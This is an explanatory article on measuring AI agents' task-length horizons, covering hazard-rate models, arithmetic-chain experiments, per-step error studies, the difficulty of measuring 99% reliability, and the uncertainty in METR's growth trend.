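| 15 minutes | 75% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 14% | 16% | 20% |

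The differences are only a few percentage points, so estimating k takes many tasks. Anything other than difficulty that makes runs of the same task succeed or fail together will look like a rising hazard.

By the same argument, the four-out-of-four horizon should be shorter than the ordinary one by a factor of 4^(1/k), which is four if the hazard is constant. Merlet Echavarría's factors of about 2.4 correspond to a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model.

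### What METR's runs imply

Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's public data for its original and newer task suites. The suites share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. Zhao looked most closely at frontier models, which the paper defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older data included five of these models and the newer data included ten.

No 95% interval in the main analyses lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one. But for many frontier models, the interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of 1/k was 0.53 (k of about 1.9), with an interval from 0.29 to 0.93.

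| Data used | Frontier models with an interval entirely above k = 1, older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the most worrying, because the result disappeared from the newer data when Zhao dropped the tasks whose human times METR had estimated. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which may partly explain this, but the estimates moved too. Across all eligible models in the newer data, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks only and 0.98 with estimated ones only. The combined figure is oddly lower than both of the others, though the figures don't cover the same set of models. Mixing two kinds of task may create extra variation in difficulty, which makes runs agree more and pushes the estimate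 towards a rising hazard. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either.

The method also assumes that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. For the frontier models in the newer data, an extra correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would be enough to bring the estimate back to a constant hazard. Zhao's comparison of batches suggests that the correlation within batches is smaller, but it can't rule out something that affects every batch. The method further assumes that nobody used earlier results to choose which tasks to rerun. If METR had rerun hard, long tasks more often, for example, the estimate of k could be wrong.

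Zhao also assumes the success curve is logistic, and its slope depends on the task suite. GPT-5's slope, β, was 1.11 in the older data, which on its own would imply a rising hazard in Zhao's model. In the newer data it was about 0.79, which is compatible with a rising or falling hazard.

Zhao reports that *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review, independently used repeated runs to correct the Weibull fits and also found shapes above 1. The agreement is reassuring about the statistics, but both analyses use METR's data and need one more assumption that those data can't test.

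### Is a long task a short task that continues?

A success curve can describe progress through a task only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. These rates are consistent with at least three patterns of failure within the two-hour tasks.

| Hazard inside the two-hour tasks | Gets through the first hour | Gets through the second hour, given the first | Completes the task |
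|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| Constant | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Falling | 60% | 83% | 50% |

Only the first row satisfies the prefix assumption. In the other two, the longer task is harder from the start, perhaps because it comes with longer instructions or more code. METR's data record whether the agent completed each task, and that result is the same in every row. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never raises the agent's chance of completing it, some model that satisfies the prefix assumption will fit such data exactly. More runs or a better statistical method can't show that the assumption is false, so someone has to check the agent's work partway through.

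Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 correct answers are the same in both. Zhao wrote down the main tests and froze the analysis code before producing any results, although no outside registry holds the documents.

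In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 24-step and 48-step versions of 100 problems, eight times each. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions, but the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. It did better on those steps in the shorter version for 65 problems and in the longer version for 17, with 18 tied.

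Two later experiments on new problems gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 15.5 in the pilot. In one of them, which used the settings the model's developers recommend, nearly all of the gap came from the end of the shorter problem. Among runs that reached step 19, 1.8% failed by the end of step 24 when the problem ended there, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Problems of 24 steps were too easy for a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared problems of 48 and 96 steps. Accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer problems. Of the 800 runs at that length, 69 gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Even if all 69 had been correct on those steps, the gap would have been at least 22.8 points.

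On longer problems, the model has to both read longer lists and produce more values. To separate the two, Zhao gave the models the longer lists but asked for only the first half of the values, with an added sentence explaining this.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the input | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| More values requested | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Effect of the added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
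| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists account for the whole gap on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. They lengthened Qwen3-8B's input by only 144 tokens, the fragments of words and numbers that a language model processes. Zhao could not determine why this mattered so much. Picking the right entry from a longer list may be harder, but the model also wrote longer reasoning when the lists were longer, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

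The prefix assumption failed in all these experiments, but the hazard also rose within the longer problems. If a run's average hazard had not risen with progress, its chance of completing all 48 steps would have been at least the square of its chance of completing the first 24. In the pilot, the chance of completing all 48 was on average 50 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses checkpoints within the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

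End-of-task results made the rise look steeper than it was. In one experiment, they gave a k of 7.5, while the checkpoints gave 4.2. Zhao doesn't consider the size of this difference reliable, because the method tends to overestimate k when it has only end-of-task results. But we would expect a difference in this direction if the early steps of longer problems are harder.

The later steps were not difficult in themselves. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, it made about as few mistakes as on an ordinary 24-step problem. Restarting from an intermediate result in real work requires someone to know that the result is correct.

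The pilot tested two small models on arithmetic, and nobody knows how well a number of steps corresponds to hours of human work. But a modest effect would be enough to change the conclusion about METR's agents. By Zhao's formulas, the k of 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 is compatible with a constant hazard if doubling the length of a task makes each minute of it about 1.8 times as risky. In the pilot, doubling the length multiplied the number of runs that failed in the first 24 steps by 2.2. So the estimate for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that the model's hazard rises during a task, and the fitted curves are no evidence that it falls.

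### Counting mistakes step by step

Other researchers have looked at individual steps, which should be more direct. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports that the hazard accelerates. Mittal ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and found that average accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third.

This drop is not evidence of a rising hazard. A hazard rate is calculated only from runs that have not failed yet, whereas Mittal averaged over all steps, including those after a run's first mistake. Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from a mistake, so accuracy per step has to fall even if the hazard is constant. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step until its first mistake, and gets everything wrong afterwards, its average accuracy will be about 90% over the first ten steps and about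 60% over steps 21 to 30.

Inconsistencies in the study are another reason for caution. It claims that success follows a geometric law in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, which would mean a constant hazard. It then uses that law to project 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. In the text, eight of the nine models have perfect or near-perfect success on the shortest version of one task, but in the accompanying table only seven do. Mittal has released the raw runs, so someone could calculate the hazard properly by leaving out everything after each run's first mistake.

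Slides for Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, give a clearer example of success falling faster than a constant hazard allows. The models had to track a changing state exactly, and a single wrong step counted as failure. Success was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. A constant risk per step that gave 78% at 10 steps would give 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. Differences in difficulty among puzzles of the same length can't explain this, because they make the curve fall more slowly. But these results also show only whether the whole task succeeded, so the longer puzzles may have been harder for the models from the first step.

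The most informative experiment on single steps comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, so models could fail only in carrying out the steps. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first.

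Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This avoids counting one mistake repeatedly, which Mittal's measure may do, but it still includes turns after the first mistake.

To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even though the conversation was the same length. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Self-conditioning could help explain why mistakes by software agents come in clusters.

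The case with a fully correct record matters most for the hazard rate, because a run that has not failed yet has no mistakes in it. With such a record, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so their risk of a first mistake seems to rise. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. On this task, then, a large model's hazard hardly changes over 100 turns as long as it makes no mistakes, and most of the deterioration comes after the first mistake.

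Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The models did not refer to those answers in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did no harm. Ignoring earlier answers helps in a task where each turn can be right regardless of them, but an agent that has introduced a bug into its own code has to notice the bug before it can repair it.

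## How long a task can an agent do at 80%, 99% or higher?

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs to know how often it fails, not at which stage. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because they need high reliability and the results are hard to check. For such tasks, the 99% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon. METR's formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve.

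### Three curves for one agent

METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The table extends three curves from those figures to higher success rates. The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it passes through only the 50% point. The logistic curve (β = 0.59) and the Weibull curve (κ = 0.49) pass through both points.

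| Success level | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves differ by at most about one percentage point on tasks of up to 12 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.7 and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of six. Both curves are almost flat near 100% success, so a tiny difference in success rate becomes a large difference in task length.

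The curves separate because failures become rarer at different rates as tasks get shorter. For short tasks, cutting the length tenfold makes failure about ten times rarer under a constant hazard, four times rarer on this logistic curve and three times rarer on this Weibull curve. These differences compound with every further cut in length.

Sampling error affects the 99% horizon less than the choice of curve does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon would then be between about 5 minutes and an hour, a factor of 12. Switching from the constant-hazard curve to the Weibull curve changes the 99% horizon by a factor of almost 90.

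In the fits Ord discusses, the gap between the two more flexible curves is larger, with the Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth of the logistic one. The gap in the table is smaller because both curves there must pass through the same 80% point, while curves fitted separately to the data can differ in slope and 80% horizon.

The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton (2026) found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. The two curves gave nearly equal horizons at success levels between 20% and 80%. Hamilton roughly estimates that telling them apart using very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks, if models fail on around one in ten thousand.

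In the less extreme case in the table, 19-second tasks, the logistic curve predicts 99.0% success and the Weibull curve predicts 98.4%. Even here, a tester would need about 2,500 separate tasks of that length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. But he thinks the bigger lesson may be that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is the safer conclusion. Toxicologists faced the same uncertainty when they extended well-fitting curves to one-in-a-million risks.

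### What a few easy failures do to the fit

The 80% horizon also depends on the method, though much less. For METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry tried 11 alternatives to the standard fit:

- One kept the logistic curve but gave every agent the same slope.
- Two capped success at 99.5%, and one of these also allowed for attempts at the same task having similar results.
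- Two replaced the logistic curve with a Weibull curve or a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly.
- Two changed how the fit penalizes errors, using squared error with either a logistic or a Cauchy curve.
- Four did not assume a formula for the curve. The simplest took the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon and often raised the 80% horizon. Other agents' results generally varied less.

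Much of the disagreement comes from failures on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. METR's method penalizes each result by the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. The penalty for a failure is 6.9 if the curve predicted 99.9% success, but only 0.69 if it predicted 50%.

The fit therefore lowers the curve at the easy end to avoid these large penalties. Because it has only two parameters, it does this mainly by making the whole curve shallower. Squared error penalizes the surprising failure less heavily, only about four times as much as the unsurprising one.

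This is why, when Barry counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to about two hours. Fitting a logistic curve through the 50% and 80% horizons implies a proportionally much larger change at 99%, from 19 seconds to almost four minutes.

In the altered data, the agent never fails a task under 15 minutes, yet the fitted curve predicts that it will fail one four-minute task in a hundred. The curve is too rigid to be a good guide to success on short tasks, even when the data about them are perfect.

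Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped substantially with this change. Barry thinks this is because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the far end of the model's curve, and failures on easy tasks could move the 50% point a long way.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect, because it penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

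Barry capped success at 99.5%, partly because some research suggests that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. If an agent has such a limit, it has no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed that often. A logistic or Weibull curve would still give a 99.9% horizon, since both approach 100% success as tasks get shorter.

### Two readings from one curve

METR reads its 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so they aren't separate measurements. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at hard tasks (those it completes about 20% of the time), even if it performs exactly as before on easier ones. The extra successes make the curve shallower.

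If all agents have the same slope, as in the version that predicts held-back tasks best, an agent's 80% horizon adds no information beyond its 50% horizon. With a common β of 0.9, for example, every agent's 80% horizon is 21% of its 50% horizon, so an analyst could calculate it without looking at how the agent did on easy tasks.

Kwa describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and would prefer a more flexible curve when there is enough data. METR's suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. A slower method would also be hard to run, because reproducing METR's full results requires fitting about 300,000 logistic curves, mostly for confidence intervals.

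The 80% horizon can still be tested against results. Nguyen and Fithian used a scoring rule that gives a penalty of 0.8 when an agent fails a task shorter than its estimated 80% horizon and 0.2 when it completes a longer one, regardless of how much shorter or longer the task is. On held-back families of tasks, their more flexible curves scored better than the logistic curve at both 50% and 80%, so the data contain enough information to improve on METR's 80% figures.

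The same test would be nearly useless at 99%. The penalty would be 0.99 for a failure below the horizon and only 0.01 for a success above it, so a few failures could decide the result. Even at 50% and 80%, Nguyen and Fithian found the scores noisy and averaged them over success levels up to five percentage points either side. The same averaging isn't possible around 99%, because five points higher would exceed 100%.

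The exact 80% figure is still uncertain. METR found that leaving out its published tasks generally changed 80% horizons more than 50% horizons, and lowered the 80% horizons for most recent models. Errors in the human completion times also tend to make the 80% horizon too short. Moss's disputed estimates put the 80% horizon even lower for a task picked at random.

### Three hundred tasks without a failure

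Instead of extending a curve, testers can run agents on enough tasks to measure 99% success directly. Suppose an agent completes all of 300 separate tasks. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

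If the agent fails one task, the tester needs about 475 tasks in total to support the same claim, and with two failures about 630. An agent also has to be much better than 99% to have a good chance of passing all 300 tasks. If its true success rate is 99.5%, it has a 22% chance, and at 99.9% it has a 74% chance.

Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If each band covered a fourfold range of lengths, spanning one second to 30 hours would take nine bands and 2,700 tasks. That is about 12 times the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time of Barry's analysis.

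Running the agent six times on each of 50 tasks would not be a substitute for 300 separate tasks, because its attempts at the same task often have the same result. Even 300 separate tasks could be misleading if they resembled each other. Kwa worries that a narrow set might leave out the kind of task the agent would fail in actual use. If one job in fifty involves an unusual file format that the agent can't handle, it could score 100% on a suite without that format even though its real success rate was 98%.

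Another reason METR gives for not publishing 99% horizons is that they would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. On a ten-second task, for instance, reading the instructions could take up most of the time. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 help measure performance on long tasks, but they don't solve this problem.

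### When the task itself is broken

At a 99% success rate, faulty tasks can cause more failures than the agent's own mistakes. A task may have impossible instructions, or its scoring program may reject a correct answer. Suppose one task in 200 is broken so that every agent fails it, and testers measure the success curve directly. The table shows how this changes the horizons of an agent with Opus 4.6's logistic curve.

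| Success level | True horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 11 hours 48 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 6 seconds |

The broken tasks hardly affect the first two horizons but cut the third by about two-thirds. At 99%, an agent can fail only one task in 100, and the broken tasks already account for half of those failures. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero, as Kwa notes. The share of broken or mislabelled tasks therefore has to be far below 1%.

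When the failure rate is near 1%, accepting wrong answers distorts the measurement less than rejecting right ones. A scoring program that accepts one wrong answer in ten makes a failure rate of 1.1% look like 1%, while one that rejects one right answer in a hundred makes a failure rate of 1% look like 2%.

A very reliable agent fails so rarely that reviewers could examine every failure by hand. They would also need to check a sample of the passes, because checking only the failures would remove the scoring errors that make the agent look worse and leave in those that make it look better.

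### Beyond the reach of testing

By the rule of three, showing 99.9% success takes 3,000 tasks without a failure. Each additional nine takes ten times as many, so showing 99.99% takes 30,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed for systems such as flight controls, for which the permitted chance of failure might be one in a billion on a ten-hour mission.

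If the hazard is constant, such a system has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the test. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one of six experimental programs, the failure rate dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. But if that trend continued, the program would meet the required standard only after testers removed 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

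Engineers can also run several independently written programs and let them vote. If the programs fail independently, the calculated reliability is very high, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. The problem is worse when several copies of an AI agent vote, since repeated runs of one agent often fail on the same tasks.

Faster testing is more promising for agents. Butler and Finelli show that if a program receives one input a month in use, but each test input takes a tenth of a second, it could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days. They set this aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. An agent that does one long task a day is closer to the program with monthly inputs, and its owner can run many copies at once. But producing enough different tasks and checking the answers can take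 longer than running the tests.

Their result also leaves 99% success measurable. They class anything that fails more than once in a thousand hours as low-reliability. An agent that completes 99% of one-hour tasks fails about once per hundred hours of human time, which puts it in that class. A few hundred good tasks of that length could confirm its success rate, though no practical number could confirm the reliability required of flight controls.

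Other work on safety-critical software supports this distinction. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but says that such tests can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

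### Does the 99% horizon follow the same trend?

METR's reply to people who want a higher threshold is that the trends for 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so it expects the true horizons at higher reliability levels to grow similarly. Hamilton's fits support this, since the shape of the curve stayed much the same as models improved.

But the reply addresses only the rate of growth, and the starting point is still unknown. If the 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 10 minutes, the horizon would have to double about two and a half times to reach an hour, which would take a year and a half at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured. If it was 7 seconds, it would have to double nine times, which would take more than five years.

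The trends may also differ for a while even if they agree in the long run. On the plateau between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for agents, so a horizon can rise quickly with little improvement in the agent. An agent's 50% horizon reaches this range first, then its 80% horizon, and its 99% horizon last, so each would grow quickly at a different time.

Small changes in slope make it hard to check METR's expectation with fitted curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points puts its 99% horizon at 38 seconds. Opus 4.6, a year later, had a 50% horizon 12 times as long and an 80% horizon nearly five times as long, but its 99% horizon, calculated the same way, was half as long, at 19 seconds.

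METR changed the task suite and corrected its fitting procedure between the two estimates, and a few failures on short tasks can make a fitted curve much shallower. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that the newer model was less reliable on easy tasks. The true 99% horizon may well have grown, as METR expects, but finding out would take a test with far more short tasks.

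## What does the 50% horizon do well, and how far can it be compared?

The 50% horizon measures how fast agents have improved over several years better than it measures how good any one agent is. In a list of misreadings that METR (2026) published in January, Thomas Kwa writes that the most important results were the rate of growth and the date when it implied agents would reach month-long tasks, and that any particular model's exact horizon mattered less.

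### One scale from GPT-2 onwards

A benchmark usually reports the percentage of tasks a model solves. That percentage means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, and it stops being informative when the best models get close to 100%. The 50% horizon is expressed in human working time, which most people have a feel for. Cotra, who works at METR, calls human time "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive".

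A scale in hours also has no upper limit, so it can fit both very weak and very strong models. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a horizon of a few seconds at most. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's is about 12 hours. GPT-2 would score zero on an ordinary test hard enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 would get nearly full marks on one easy enough for GPT-2.

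The measurements come from two different task suites, though. When METR released its larger suite in January 2026, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 earlier models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The new estimates for the 14 generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so it is reasonable to plot old and new measurements together.

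### Why the trend survives errors

METR finds the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date:

log₂ h = a + (months since the start)/D

Here D is the doubling time in months. If every human time in the suite is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is twice as long too. This adds 1 to a and leaves D unchanged.

ErnestScribbler checked how far this protection extends by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. If the human times for every task were wrong in the same direction, by as much as two contractors typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way.

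The long span of the data explains much of this. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly 14 to 16 times in seven years. If the 12-hour figure alone were wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the average doubling time would change by less than 10%.

The same error matters far more over a single year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 59 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6, released a year later, is 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The true doubling time would be five months if the 12-hour figure were 2.3 times too long, and two and a half months if it were 2.3 times too short. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has a related worry that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

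ErnestScribbler describes another bias that could affect the doubling time. If stronger contractors did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and the time horizon would be growing faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The trend in horizons also stays exponential when the tasks or the success curve change. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, calculated without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, although with a shorter doubling time. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* says that many success curves other than the logistic still give an exponential trend.

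The growth rate of the 50% horizon has changed. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, which means doubling about every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

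A good fit to past horizons isn't enough to justify such forecasts. According to METR, an exponential fits the horizons of AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. But Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to the newer data and found that they fit equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

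Cotra's own forecast shows that the trend can be useful for forecasting but also far off. On 14 January 2026, she noted that the long-run trend implied a longest horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

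### The November 2026 update

By then METR was running out of long tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing humans on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

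The suite Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November has longer tasks and more open-ended work. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal relayed The Information's figure for the strongest agents, a horizon of about a working week.

If a working week is 40 hours, two more doublings would bring agents to a working month. Even at the original seven-month pace, that would happen in early 2028, two years earlier than METR first extrapolated. But 40 hours is also within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that METR gave for Opus 4.6 in February, so the two figures alone don't show how much agents improved during the year.

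Agents did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the weak results.

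### One slope for every agent

METR's results are easier to predict if we assume that agents' curves never cross, which would mean that agents rank the same at every level of success. This is the best reply to a critic who accepts the trend but objects that 50% horizons rank agents wrongly at other levels, as they did with the imaginary agents A and B.

In the March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested each type of curve by leaving out one agent's results on one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. Barry first moved each agent's slope part of the way towards the average slope. The predictions kept improving as the slopes moved closer to the average, and the curves with the same slope for every agent had the lowest error of all on both measures.

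Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a different split, dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and the common slope did better than separate slopes on 11. The exception was a score for the 50% horizon itself that weighted every task equally.

If two agents share a β of 0.9 and one has twice the other's 50% horizon, its odds of success are 1.87 times the other's, whether the task takes one minute or ten hours. The 50% horizon is therefore enough to rank them.

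Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each agent an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, more closely than the fuller model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability even where its hours are wrong.

A common slope can work well even if agents' true slopes differ. Suppose the true slopes typically differ from the average by 0.1, but METR's estimate of each slope is typically off by 0.2. The average is then usually a better guess at an agent's slope than METR's estimate for that agent, even though almost no agent has exactly the average slope.

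Differences in slope that are too small to detect can still be important. Two agents with the same 50% horizon and slopes of 0.8 and 1.0 have 80% horizons that differ by 41% and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than three. METR has little data on the easy tasks that would reveal such differences, so the evidence for a common ranking is strongest near the middle of the curve.

The ranking also applies only to averages over METR's mix of tasks. For example, Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems, and including more or fewer of them could change the order. An agent that leads at every task length can still fail a particular job that a lower-ranked agent does well.

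### How much of a difference is real?

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon extends to more than 20 hours, 11 times its lower end. The gap is about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the original doubling rate. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because agents tend to find the same tasks hard. A suite with too many easy tasks, for example, lengthens every agent's horizon. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

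The intervals reflect the limited number of tasks, which Barry considers the main source of uncertainty. They don't account for errors in the human times. Barry compared contractors who had done the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true time. Taking the geometric mean of three attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.8, but many of the longest tasks have no successful attempts to average.

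Errors in METR's task times probably make the strongest agents' horizons too long. A task is more likely to end up among the longest in the suite if METR has overestimated its length, so the recorded times at that end are probably too long on the whole. Barry tried to estimate the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The result suggests that frontier agents' 50% horizons would be about 30% shorter with perfect times, but the uncertainty range runs from no change to a 60% reduction.

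Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them made horizons 28% to 47% longer. Other reasonable choices also change the result. According to Kwa, using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen horizons by about 25%. Kwa also says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would do the tasks faster than METR's contractors did.

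A horizon can also misrepresent performance on tasks close to its own length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published 50% and 80% horizons imply a success rate of about 39% on 90-minute tasks, but the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long.

### A tenfold gain that means little

METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis, so an improvement from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first improvement is much easier, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for agents.

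Suppose three agents have 50% horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. Each agent's odds of success halve whenever the time a task takes a human doubles, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where the odds fall by only a fifth across the whole range.

| Human time of the task | Agent with 3-minute horizon | Agent with 30-minute horizon | Agent with 5-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 56% | 93% |
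| 30 minutes | 44% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 hours | 7% | 9% | 50% |
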